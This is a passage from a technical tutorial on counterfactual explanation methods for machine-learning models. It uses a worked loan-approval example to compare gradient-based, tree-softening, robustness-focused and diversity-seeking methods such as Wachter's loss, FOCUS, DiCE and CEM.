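# Four families of counterfactual explanation methods: instance-based, decision-tree, loss-optimisation and heuristic-search

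## What counterfactual explanations are and the four families of methods

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a machine-learning model would have had to differ for the model to produce another decision. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application might tell the applicant that it would have lent to her if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to argue that an explanation can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, even if it doesn't describe the model's inner workings. Many models in use are *black boxes*, which means that a person cannot follow their reasoning directly. The usual examples are neural networks and *tree ensembles*, which combine the outputs of many decision trees (random forests and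 boosted trees are the common kinds).

Finding a counterfactual is a search problem, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to solve it. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, sorted the methods into four families by how they search: minimising a loss function, searching heuristically, selecting real examples, or using decision trees.

### Definitions

A black box b makes a decision y = b(x) about the *query instance* x, the input whose decision someone wants explained. In Guidotti's first definition, a counterfactual explanation for y is an instance x′ such that b(x′) ≠ y and the difference between x and x′ is minimal. The applicant sees only the feature values of x′ that differ from those of x. Guidotti deliberately leaves "minimal" open, because it can mean changing few features or changing them by small amounts.

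His second definition describes a *counterfactual explainer* as a function f_k that takes the query instance x, the black box b and a set X of known instances, and returns a set C of at most k valid counterfactuals, where k is the number requested. C is empty if the explainer finds none. The set X is the *reference data*, often the model's training data.

In practice, some explainers depart from these definitions and return instances that do not change the decision. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, therefore filter the output of every method they use before making any comparisons. It is safer to use *counterfactual* for any altered version of the query instance that a method returns, and to check its *validity* separately, meaning whether the black box gives it the desired decision. When there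 are more than two possible decisions, a different decision may still not be the desired one.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish between weak and strong validity. Suppose the explanation given to an applicant is "a debt of 5,000". Weak validity requires that the decision changes when this applicant's debt becomes 5,000 and everything else stays the same. Strong validity requires that nobody with a debt of 5,000 gets the applicant's original decision, whatever their income. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can satisfy strong validity while always returning an explanation and using only values that differ from the applicant's own.

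A counterfactual explanation may not hold as a general rule. Suppose a model uses two yes/no features and approves people with exactly one "yes". For an applicant with two "no"s, the only possible change is from "no" to "yes", and any explanation built from that new value also fits a person with two "yes"es, whom the model also refuses. According to Amgoud and Cooper's analysis, nearly all existing explainers produce explanations tied to the individual case, so "cut your debt to 5,000" applies to one applicant and is not a lending rule.

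A counterfactual explanation describes a profile that would have earned the loan, but not the actions that would have produced that profile. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*. Identifying the actions requires knowing how the features affect one another, since a better-paid job in another city may bring new debts. Wachter and colleagues hold every other variable constant, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) also note in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that the advice works only if the bank is still using the same model when the applicant comes back.

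### A loan model small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a bank's model computes a score from income and debt, both in thousands:

s = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2

The approval probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the bank grants the loan when the score s is at least 0, or equivalently when p is at least 0.5. The applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, so her score is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. Her approval probability is about 0.27, and the bank refuses. This model is much simpler than a typical black box, so anyone can work out the best answer and compare a method's output with it.

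Comparing a change in income with a change in debt takes a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD). To get it for income, take the median income, measure how far each person's income lies from it, and take the median of those distances. The *scaled cost* of moving from x to x′ is then the sum over all features k:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

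A feature that varies a lot across the population is cheap to change on this scale, and using medians keeps a few extreme customers from distorting it. Summing absolute changes, instead of squared ones, also tends to produce answers in which most features stay as they were. Let the deviations be 8 for income and 5 for debt, calculated over all the bank's customers. Four of those customers serve as reference data:

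| Customer | Income | Debt | Score | Decision | Scaled cost from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 4 | 0.6 | granted | 1.70 |
| B | 45 | 10 | 0.5 | granted | 1.875 |
| C | 35 | 10 | −0.5 | refused | 0.625 |
| D | 39 | 10 | −0.1 | refused | 1.125 |

The applicant needs one more point of score. Raising her income by a and cutting her debt by b adds 0.1a + 0.2b points, at a scaled distance of a/8 + b/5. She can gain the full point by raising her income from 30 to 40, a distance of 10/8 = 1.25, or by cutting her debt from 10 to 5, a distance of 5/5 = 1.0. Any mixture of the two that adds exactly one point falls between these distances, so the smallest valid change is to cut the debt to 5.

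### Where the qualities collide

Scaled cost measures *proximity*, which is how close the counterfactual is to the query instance under a chosen distance. The choice of distance can change which counterfactual is closest. Under Euclidean distance, the closest approved point has an income of 32 and a debt of 6. It changes both features, so it does worse on *sparsity*, the number of features changed (fewer is better). *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) counts a counterfactual as good only if it changes at most two features, a limit based on psychological arguments about what people can take in.

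*Plausibility* is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real data. One simple measure, which Guidotti uses, is the distance to the nearest known example. On the loan model, with distances on the same scale as the cost, it ranks the candidates quite differently from proximity:

| Income, debt | Scaled cost | Features changed | Distance to nearest reference customer |
|---|---|---|---|
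| 30, 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.70 (A) |
| 32, 6 | 1.05 | 2 | 0.65 (A) |
| 40, 10 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.125 (D) |
| 34, 4 | 1.70 | 2 | 0 (A herself) |

The smallest change leads to the point furthest from any real customer, and the only fully realistic counterfactual requires the largest change. Verma and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with two routes across the decision boundary (the line between refusal and approval), a short one that leaves the region where the data lie and a longer one that stays inside it.

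The income of 40 is a weaker counterfactual than this suggests. Its nearest neighbour is D, whom the bank refused, so it looks realistic but not much like a successful application. Some evaluations therefore add *discriminative power*, the share of a counterfactual's nearest neighbours that receive the desired decision. Stępka and colleagues point out that favouring proximity moves a counterfactual towards the decision boundary, while favouring discriminative power moves it away, into a region where most decisions are approvals. The applicant might well want some distance from the boundary, because with a debt of 5 her score is exactly 0, and a debt of 5.01 would lead to another refusal.

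*Actionability* means that the counterfactual changes only features that the person can change, and only in directions open to them. Age, for example, can only increase. If our applicant's debt is a mortgage that she cannot repay early, the counterfactual at cost 1.0 is useless to her and the lowest cost available to her is 1.25. A counterfactual that changes race or sex is also useless as advice, but it can expose bias in the model. However, as Wachter and colleagues note, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

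A method can also return several counterfactuals, and *diversity* is how much they differ from each other. In the loan problem, the two counterfactuals that require the smallest changes are a debt of 5 and a trivial variation on it, such as a debt slightly below 5. Giving the applicant a real choice means including the income of 40, even though this makes the average change larger.

*Instability* is how much the counterfactuals differ between similar query instances, or between runs on the same one. Suppose the bank refuses two more applicants, both with a debt of 10, one earning 34 and the other 35, and a method returns the nearest approved customer to each. The applicant on 34 is closest to A, at a distance of 1.2, and is told to cut her debt to 4. The applicant on 35 is closest to B, at a distance of 1.25, and is told to earn 45. A difference of one thousand in income has changed the advice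 from reducing debt to earning more, even though the smallest changes that would get the two applicants approved are nearly identical, a debt of 7 and a debt of 7.5. Using only real examples is the surest way to make counterfactuals plausible, but it can reduce stability as well as proximity.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, concludes that there are no clear guidelines for judging counterfactuals by any single measure beyond checking validity. In Guidotti's benchmarks, no explainer had every desired quality at once. User studies cited by Stępka and colleagues suggest that people prefer counterfactuals that do reasonably well on several criteria, which is some reason not to optimise for only one.

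### Why not try everything?

One way to find the best counterfactual under any measure is to test every candidate, a brute-force procedure that Guidotti describes as a grid search. The search divides each feature's range into steps, substitutes every combination of the resulting values into the query instance, queries the black box with each candidate, and keeps those that flip the decision. It works with any model. For the loan, incomes from 0 to 100 thousand and debts from 0 to 50 thousand, in steps of one thousand, make 101 × 51 = 5,151 candidates, which a computer can test in an instant.

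With 20 features and ten alternative values for each, there are 11^20 candidates, or about 6.7 × 10^20. Testing them all at a million queries a second would take about 21 million years. Guidotti gives the complexity as on the order of (m choose m′) × m × r, where m is the number of features, m′ the largest number that may change together and r the number of values tried. This estimate looks too low, because it grows only in proportion to r, while testing every joint combination takes r^m′ queries for each group of m′ features.

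Lowering m′ and r makes the search feasible but gives worse answers. Allowing at most three of the 20 features to change reduces the count to about 1.2 million, but the search then misses every counterfactual that needs more than three changes. Coarser steps can also miss good counterfactuals. If income and debt on the loan model move only in steps of 4 from the applicant's current values, the grid skips the debt of 5, and the closest valid point on it is an income of 34 with a debt of 6. That point is at a distance of 1.3 instead of 1.0 and changes two features when changing one would be enough. Picking features and values at random is faster still but offers no guarantee; Guidotti remarks that it could return ten changes when two would have been enough.

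### Four ways to search

Each of the four families is a different way to examine far fewer candidates. Stępka and colleagues call them methodological paradigms, and the term fits because methods in the same family share a procedure but can produce explanations of different quality.

*Optimisation* methods, as Guidotti defines them, use an existing optimisation algorithm to minimise a loss function that accounts for the desired properties. Most published explainers are of this type. For the loan, the loss might be the scaled cost plus a penalty for falling short of approval, and the algorithm would adjust income and debt together until the total stopped falling.

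*Heuristic search* methods make local choices that each reduce a cost function. One such method could try lowering the applicant's debt by one thousand and, separately, raising her income by one thousand, keep whichever change improves the score more, and repeat. Five rounds bring her to a debt of 5. The search happens to reach the best answer here because the model's boundary is a straight line. Guidotti concludes that, in general, heuristics run faster than optimisation but their solutions need not be optimal.

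*Instance-based* methods select the most similar examples from a dataset. In their plainest form they would give the applicant customer A, at cost 1.7.

*Decision-tree* methods approximate the black box with a decision tree, a chain of yes/no tests on the features, and read counterfactuals off its branches. The tree is a *surrogate*, a simple model trained to imitate the black box. One tree that fits all four reference customers approves anyone with a debt of 7 or less, and otherwise anyone with an income above 42. Its first branch suggests cutting the debt to 7, but there the real score is −0.4 and the bank still refuses. Whatever comes out of a surrogate has to go back to the black box for checking. (Guidotti grants that the instance-based and decision-tree families could count as branches of heuristic search.)

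### What a method needs to see

Every explainer in Guidotti's second definition receives reference data, but explainers differ in how closely they stick to that data. Smyth and Keane call a counterfactual *endogenous* if it uses only feature values that occur in known instances, and *exogenous* if it is built without that restriction. Exogenous values can be unrealistic, as in their example of a house that would sell for more if it had 2.32 bedrooms. Smyth and Keane apply both terms to synthetic counterfactuals, while Guidotti extends "endogenous" to whole examples taken from the data. Such examples are seldom enough, because few of them make good counterfactuals. In 95% of the datasets that Keane and Smyth had examined earlier, fewer than 1% of the available counterfactuals differed from the query instance in two features or fewer.

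Guidotti holds that endogenous counterfactuals naturally guarantee plausibility. That seems too strong for those that mix values from different people. Combining the applicant's income of 30 with A's debt of 4 gives a valid counterfactual, with a score of 0.2, and a smaller change than A at 1.2. Both values come from real people, but no reference customer has this combination. With more features, the mixture could be absurd, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job.

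Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Verma and colleagues distinguish three levels. *Query access* means submitting inputs and getting back only the outputs, which is enough for genetic algorithms and most other heuristics. *Gradient access* adds the derivatives, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes. Methods that need it work only on differentiable models such as neural networks. *Structure access* means having the model's full internal form. Exact solvers need this, as do methods that traverse the nodes of a tree ensemble.

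These levels of access do not correspond to the four families. Guidotti's optimisation family alone includes methods that follow gradients and methods that pass the model's complete structure to a solver. Karimi and colleagues also distinguish methods that need the probability behind a decision, not just the decision, and methods that need the dataset as well as the model. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that research on explanations tends to assume query access and research on attacks tends to assume full access, even though someone explaining a model can usually inspect its internals and an attacker usually cannot.

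For the loan applicant, query access gives only "refused" or, at best, the approval probability of 0.27. Structure access gives the weights, 0.1 for income and −0.2 for debt, and the constant −2, from which we can calculate the smallest change that would get her approved. Gradient access gives the rates at which the approval probability changes at her current position, rising by about 0.020 per extra thousand of income and falling by about 0.039 per extra thousand of debt. These rates show which way to move and how steep the slope is, but not how far away the decision boundary is.

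## Gradient descent on a loss: the method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell

Many methods in the optimisation family are variations on a loss function that Wachter and colleagues published in a law journal. Their purpose was as much legal as technical. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation mentions an explanation of automated decisions only once, in a recital with no binding force. Wachter and colleagues argued that companies should offer counterfactuals anyway, for approvals as well as refusals. The proposal is only practical if finding counterfactuals takes little computation, so they showed that the tools used to train neural networks can also find counterfactuals.

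### The loss and the loop

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on fixed data. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, to minimise

L(x′) = λ(b(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

b(x′) is the model's numerical output, such as an approval probability, not the yes/no decision. y′ is the target output, and d is the scaled distance defined earlier. The squared term measures how far the prediction is from the target. The weight λ sets how much extra distance is acceptable to bring the prediction closer to the target.

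On paper, the method minimises the loss over x′ while maximising it over λ. An unlimited λ would make any gap between prediction and target infinitely expensive, so it amounts to demanding that b(x′) equal y′. In practice the method is a loop:

1. Choose a small λ and a starting point for x′.
2. Run gradient descent on x′ until the loss stops falling.
3. If the prediction is within a tolerance ε of the target, stop. Otherwise raise λ and go back to step 2.

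For step 2, Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, though they found that any optimiser able to train the model worked about equally well.

### The loan at increasing values of λ

The target is an approval probability of 1, and the descent starts from the applicant's own values, an income of 30 and a debt of 10. Two slopes determine how the descent proceeds.

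One is the scaled distance needed to raise the score by one point, which is still 1.0 through debt and 1.25 through income.

The other is the benefit of a point of score, which is the rate at which the squared term falls as the score rises. The probability p rises with the score at a rate of p(1 − p), so the benefit is 2λp(1 − p)². Descent lowers the debt only while this benefit exceeds 1.0, and raises income only while it exceeds 1.25.

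At the applicant's p of 0.27, the benefit is about 0.287λ. With λ = 3 it is 0.86, less than the distance penalty for changing either feature, so debt and income both stay the same. With λ = 3.6 it is 1.03, just above the penalty of 1.0 for debt, so debt starts to fall. The benefit peaks when p is one third, then shrinks to 1.0 when debt is about 6.3 and p is about 0.43. The descent stops there, with the loan still refused. With λ = 4 the benefit stays above 1.0 until p reaches 0.5, at a debt of 5. Income does not change because the benefit never exceeds 1.19, which is below the penalty for income.

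| λ | Income | Debt | Approval probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 0.27 | refused |
| 3.6 | 30 | 6.3 | 0.43 | refused |
| 4 | 30 | 5 | 0.50 | granted |
| 5.2 | 30 | 3.0 | 0.60 | granted |

With a tolerance of 0.5, the loop can stop at λ = 4, where it has found the smallest valid change. A tolerance of 0.4 requires a probability of at least 0.6 and lowers the debt to 3. A tolerance of 0.2 would produce a debt of −1.9, because the loss does not rule out negative values. To avoid such values in an experiment on diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues limited each variable to its range in the training data.

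Setting the target to 0.5, which may seem to remove the need for a tolerance, makes the descent stop just short of the decision boundary. The squared term flattens out as the prediction nears the target, so the distance term always outweighs it just before the boundary. On the loan model, the descent stops at a probability of about 0.45 when λ is 40 and 0.495 when λ is 400, so the applicant is refused in both cases.

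### Why most features stay where they are

The scaled cost is an L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes, so its slope is the same for the first pound of change as for the thousandth. A feature therefore moves only if its effect on the score outweighs the distance added from the first small change. Otherwise it stays exactly where it was, as income does here. A squared distance has a slope of zero at the starting point, so the first small change in any feature adds almost nothing to the distance, and every feature with some influence on the score moves a little. If we square the scaled changes in the loan example before adding them up, the closest approved point has an income of about 33.9 and a debt of about 7.0.

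Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and law school entrance exam score. For five students, they asked what would have to differ for the network to predict an average grade. With an unscaled squared distance and race restricted to its two real values, the search mostly changed GPA, which has a small numerical range, and gave one student a GPA of 8.4 and another −1.6. Dividing by each feature's spread brought the GPAs to within 0.3 of their true values. Switching to the L1 distance left all five GPAs unchanged, so the counterfactuals changed only the exam score and, for the two black students, race.

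### What the loss takes for granted

Measuring the distance between feature values is reasonable for pounds of debt, but the law school data coded race as 0 or 1, and the unrestricted search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search twice, once with each permitted value, and keeping the closer result. With ten yes/no features, the same fix takes 1,024 searches. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (Duong, Li and Xu, 2021) lists this difficulty with non-continuous values among the main limits of gradient-based methods.

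The loss also doesn't account for how features affect one another. In an example from Duong and colleagues, a counterfactual changes an applicant's occupation but not the education that the new occupation requires. Capping variables doesn't help, since each value is ordinary by itself. Wachter and colleagues point out that an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change that makes a network misclassify an image, is essentially a counterfactual. The altered image can have a very low loss even though it lies slightly outside the set of realistic images. Later methods add terms to the loss that reward realistic or varied counterfactuals.

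The loss also doesn't distinguish between features a person can change and those they can't. This is easier to fix, because the search can hold a feature constant. With the applicant's debt held at 10, the loop finds the income of 40 when λ reaches 5. Someone still has to say in advance which features to hold constant. Lucic and Haned (2019), in *FOCUS*, object that this often leaves developers deciding what is possible for people whose circumstances they don't know.

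### When the starting point decides the answer

Gradient descent follows the slope down from its starting point, and it can settle in a *local minimum*, a point where the loss is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall. This problem arises even with the loan model, whose boundary is straight.

Consider an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 50. Her score is −6 and her approval probability is about 0.0025. The smallest change that would get her the loan is to cut the debt to 20. But the curve is so flat at a probability of 0.0025 that the squared term falls by only about 0.005λ per point of score. Starting from her own values, the loop has to raise λ to about 203 before the descent moves at all. The squared term then has so much weight that the descent passes the boundary and settles at a debt of about 5.4.

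The same search works with λ at only 4 if it starts from a debt of 10. The distance term pulls the debt back up towards 50 until the two slopes balance, at a debt of exactly 20. So at λ = 4 the loss has two local minima, one at her original debt and one at the best counterfactual.

For this reason Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the result with the lowest loss. This helps, but in this example it would pick the wrong point at λ = 4. Staying at a debt of 50 gives a loss of about 4, while the valid counterfactual gives 7, because its distance alone is 6. Discarding invalid results before comparing losses would be safer. Random starts also mean that two runs can give the same person different advice. Wachter and colleagues treat this as an advantage and suggest offering the various minima as a diverse set, though the minima are not guaranteed to differ in a useful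 way.

### Models without a slope

A decision tree's output changes only in jumps and is constant between them. If the bank used the small tree from the previous section, with its thresholds at a debt of 7 and an income of 42, a slight change to an income of 30 or a debt of 10 would leave the output at "refused". The squared term therefore has a slope of zero, and multiplying it by λ doesn't change that. Tree ensembles have many more jumps, but their output is also constant between them.

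The gradient can instead be estimated from queries. On the original loan model, lowering the debt from 10 to 9 raises the approval probability from 0.269 to 0.310. This gives an estimated slope of 0.041 per thousand, close to the true 0.039. A 2019 method called MACEM averages such estimates over several random directions, so it needs only query access. Estimating the gradient takes extra queries. Probing each feature of a 20-feature model takes 21 queries for every step of the descent. The output must also change within the distance probed. On the small tree, lowering the debt by 2 leaves the output unchanged, but lowering it by 3 changes it abruptly.

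FOCUS, the method of Lucic and Haned, uses access to the trees' structure to replace the ensemble's stepped output with a smooth approximation. At each split in each tree, it swaps the yes/no test for a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve centred on the threshold. The test "debt of 7 or less" becomes 1/(1 + e^(σ(debt − 7))), where σ controls the steepness. An input then reaches every leaf to some degree, which FOCUS calculates by multiplying the sigmoid values along the path to that leaf. It weights each leaf's prediction by this degree, adds up the results, and replaces the ensemble's final vote with a softmax, a smooth version of picking the largest value.

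With σ = 1, the softened test gives the applicant's debt of 10 a value of 0.047 and a debt of 9 a value of 0.119, so gradient descent can follow the slope. With σ = 5, the softened tree matches the real one much more closely, but the value at a debt of 10 drops to about 0.0000003 and the slope is almost zero. Because greater accuracy makes the gradient less usable, σ needs tuning for each model.

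FOCUS uses the softened model only to compute the gradient. Its prediction term applies while the real ensemble still gives the original decision. Once that decision flips, only the distance term is left, and it pulls the counterfactual back towards the person's values. In the experiments, average distance rose until every instance had a valid counterfactual, then began to fall.

Lucic and Haned tested FOCUS on four datasets with single trees, random forests and boosted trees. FOCUS found a valid counterfactual for every instance in all 42 settings, but they chose the tuning parameters partly to achieve this, so a user with a new model should expect to do some tuning too. They mainly compared FOCUS with feature tweaking, which changes an input just enough to reach a favourable leaf in one tree. FOCUS produced significantly closer counterfactuals in 20 of 36 settings and significantly more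 distant ones in 8. It did best on ensembles and when the distance was Euclidean or cosine. Neither method was clearly better under the L1 distance, because FOCUS tends to change many features slightly. The softened models agreed with the real ones on at least 70% of instances, which was evidently enough to guide the descent. Lucic and Haned removed categorical features from the data, so they left the problem of handling them unsolved.

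### After the bank retrains

Suppose the applicant spends a year cutting her debt to 5, while the bank retrains its model and the constant in the score changes from −2 to −2.1. Her score is now −0.1, so the bank refuses her again. A debt of 4 would still have been enough. The closest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so even the smallest shift of the boundary in the wrong direction makes it invalid.

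Jiang, Marzari and colleagues (2025) used *RobustX*, a software library for comparing counterfactual methods, to explain 102 decisions of a small neural network trained on radar data. They counted a counterfactual as robust only if it would remain valid under every change to the network's parameters up to a fixed small size. A method called MCE, which uses an exact solver to find the closest valid point, produced counterfactuals at an average distance of 2.95, and none were robust. The nearest real examples were at an average distance of 5.76, and 51.6% were robust. Three methods designed for robustness, RNCE, PROPLACE and STCE, reached 100% at average distances between 6.02 and 7.30, at least twice that of MCE.

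The test measures the worst case, and a point exactly on the boundary always fails it, so the score of zero is less alarming than it looks. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested counterfactuals against actual replacement models. They trained small neural networks on four datasets and made 1,000 changed versions per dataset, covering eight kinds of change, such as retraining from a new random start, resampling the data or altering the architecture. On breast cancer data, 96% of the counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues stayed valid when the parameters moved slightly, but only 50% did when the network was retrained from a new random start. Points on the original boundary would stay valid about half the time if the new boundary were equally likely to fall on either side of them.

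Some robust methods did far better across all eight kinds of change:

- RobX moves a candidate towards a real approved example until the model's output is stable under small random changes to the input. It kept at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals valid in every test.
- RNCE, which certifies that a counterfactual survives any parameter change within set bounds, never fell below 95%.
- BetaRCE, which checks candidates against a sample of retrained models, stayed above 91%.

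A guarantee alone is not enough to predict such results. APΔS also certifies its counterfactuals against small parameter changes. On the breast cancer data, 94% of them stayed valid under those changes, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random start. Small parameter changes altered under 1% of the networks' predictions on average, while a new random start altered 4.6%, so the certificate covered the mildest kind of update. Greater caution doesn't always help, either. On HELOC, a home-loan dataset, a stricter setting of RobX increased the average distance from 0.959 to 1.367 without making the counterfactuals more robust.

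Another way to gain robustness is to steer gradient descent towards regions where data are dense. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, observe that equally good models disagree most where data are scarce, because there are few examples there to determine the boundary. Their method, DensityFlow, trains a surrogate network to sort real examples into their classes and random noise into a class of its own. The gap between the network's scores for "approved" and "noise" then indicates how densely approved examples fill a region. DensityFlow trains a second network to move inputs towards the desired decision, with a loss that combines the surrogate's prediction, the length of the path and a penalty for ending in a sparse region.

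Tan and colleagues checked each counterfactual against seven classifiers of different types, including nearest neighbours, random forests and neural networks. This is a harder test than retraining one network. The table gives the average share of valid counterfactuals across the seven classifiers, alongside the best result among four earlier robust methods.

| Dataset | DensityFlow | Best earlier method |
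|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 90.1% | 75.2% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 72.9% | 61.0% |
| HELOC (home loans) | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| Blood (donation) | 66.2% | 50.9% |

Removing the density penalty lowered DensityFlow's result on every dataset, from 66.2% to 49.5% on Blood and from 90.1% to 81.5% on Adult, so the penalty accounts for part of the gain. Even so, about a quarter or more of the checks failed on three of the four datasets. The best earlier method on HELOC was BetaRCE, at 76.5%, but it had stayed above 91% on the same dataset in Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests. The two studies set BetaRCE up differently, but the gap suggests that robustness to retraining one kind of model is a poor guide to robustness to switching to another kind.

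Robustness may also disadvantage some applicants more than others. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) reports 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets, in which robust methods pushed people towards regions where favourable outcomes dominate. Those regions tend to reflect the majority group, so the advice becomes less varied and disparities between groups grow. DensityFlow's penalty seems open to the same objection, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that historical data may represent some groups only sparsely.

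Ganesh and colleagues question why the applicant should carry the whole burden. A bank that updates its model can usually train many versions with nearly the same accuracy, and it could deploy one under which more of its past advice still holds. They show that choosing among models this way lets applicants make less cautious changes without losing validity. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues had proposed more directly that the bank could keep the old model for that applicant's next application, or promise by contract to approve her if she meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period.

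## Adding diversity and realism to the loss: DiCE and methods that use a data model

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) keeps the validity and distance terms of Wachter and colleagues' loss and adds a reward for diversity. CEM, CEGP, REVISE, C-CHVAE and PPCEF favour realistic counterfactuals by using a *data model*, a second model that captures what real inputs look like.

### One loss for a whole set

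Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k together. DiCE runs gradient descent from random starting points to minimise

(1/k) Σ yloss(c_i) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(c_i, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that miss the desired decision, and the second penalises distance from the query instance. The third rewards diversity through det(K), the determinant of a k × k matrix K whose entry in row i and column j is 1/(1 + dist(c_i, c_j)). If two counterfactuals are identical, K has two identical rows and the determinant is 0. If all the counterfactuals are far apart, the diagonal entries are still 1 but the others are close to 0, so the determinant is close to 1.

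With two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². On the loan model, the two smallest single-feature changes lead to (30, 5) and (40, 10), writing income first and debt second. They lie 10/8 + 5/5 = 2.25 apart, so the determinant is about 0.91. Replacing (40, 10) with (31, 5), a trivial variation on the first answer, cuts the distance to 0.125 and the determinant to about 0.21. Adding (31, 5) to the good pair as a third counterfactual also does damage, lowering the determinant from 0.91 to 0.19. (DiCE averages the changes over the features instead of adding them up, which gives 0.78 and 0.11 for the two pairs.)

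DiCE uses a *hinge loss* for validity. On the loan model, it equals 1 − s when the score s is below 1, and 0 otherwise. Mothilal and colleagues chose it because a squared loss keeps falling until the approval probability reaches 1, well past the point where the applicant gets her loan. With their weights, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the diverse pair has a total loss of 0.66 and the near-duplicates 1.27. If λ₂ were below about 0.12, the near-duplicates would have the lower loss.

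The hinge loss still overshoots the decision boundary because it reaches zero only at a score of 1. Suppose the applicant asks for one counterfactual. Each extra point of score takes 1 off the hinge loss and adds at least 0.5 to the weighted distance, so the descent continues until the score is 1. The resulting counterfactual has her paying off all her debt, twice the cut she needs. If λ₁ is raised above 1, any change adds more to the weighted distance than it takes off the hinge loss, so the minimum is her current, refused application. No value of λ₁ makes a debt of 5 the unique minimum.

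### Categories and the clean-up step

DiCE replaces each categorical feature with a set of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each possible value. Home ownership becomes three numbers, for renting, having a mortgage and owning outright. A penalty pushes them to sum to 1, and at the end DiCE picks the value with the largest number. Wachter and colleagues needed a separate search for every combination of values, which this method avoids. But the descent can end at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, which also sum to 1. Rounding these to "renting" produces an input some way from the one the descent reached, so the rounded input needs its own validity check.

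Every change of category counts as a distance of 1. Mothilal and colleagues considered distances based on how common each value is, but rejected them because frequency is a poor guide to how hard a change is to make. Their simpler rule has the same weakness, since it gives getting a doctorate the same distance as moving from a rented home to a mortgaged one.

The loss contains no term for sparsity, because the number of changed features has no useful gradient. DiCE instead increases sparsity after the descent, by restoring numerical features to their original values one at a time as long as the new decision holds. If the descent returned an income of 30.4 and a debt of 0, this step could put the income back to 30. It reverses only changes below a threshold, which is at most the feature's median absolute deviation. The applicant's debt has changed by 10 and its median absolute deviation is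 5, so the excessive cut stays.

### What DiCE's experiments found

Mothilal and colleagues explained 500 decisions made by small neural networks on each of four datasets, covering income, peer-to-peer loans, credit risk and reoffending. They requested up to ten counterfactuals per decision. One baseline searched from several random starting points without a diversity term, much as Wachter and colleagues had suggested.

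Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, regardless of how many were requested. On the reoffending data, no baseline found more than six such counterfactuals for any person, and most of the ten from random starts were duplicates or invalid. On the loan data, DiCE's sets were up to eleven times as diverse in their numerical features as the baselines' sets. They were also further from the query instance, as expected.

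Diversity helped less with understanding the model. To approximate how well a person could guess the network's decisions, Mothilal and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on only the original input and its counterfactuals, then measured how well it predicted those decisions for nearby inputs. On the income data, the classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.44 with four counterfactuals, while LIME, a standard method that fits a simple linear model around the input, scored 0.19. However, on three of the four datasets, sets of counterfactuals generated without a diversity term did about as well as DiCE's.

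Some counterfactuals still require changes the person can't realistically make. One counterfactual for reaching a higher income changed an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education into a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. All four counterfactuals for a loan applicant improved her loan grade, which the lender assigns. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without increasing the person's age. DiCE lets the user fix features or limit their ranges, and Mothilal and colleagues filter out known impossibilities afterwards, but someone has to write each rule.

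### Reconstruction error as a test of realism

A data model promises to learn such rules from examples. One of the first methods to use one was CEM, the contrastive explanations method, which Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, designed to find what is absent from an input. In one of their examples, a handwritten 3 would have been a 5 with one more short line at the top. The search adds a change δ to the query instance and minimises

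c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The first term penalises keeping the original decision, and the next two keep the change small and sparse. AE is an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. It must first be trained on real examples. The last term relies on the assumption that the autoencoder will rebuild realistic inputs well and strange ones badly.

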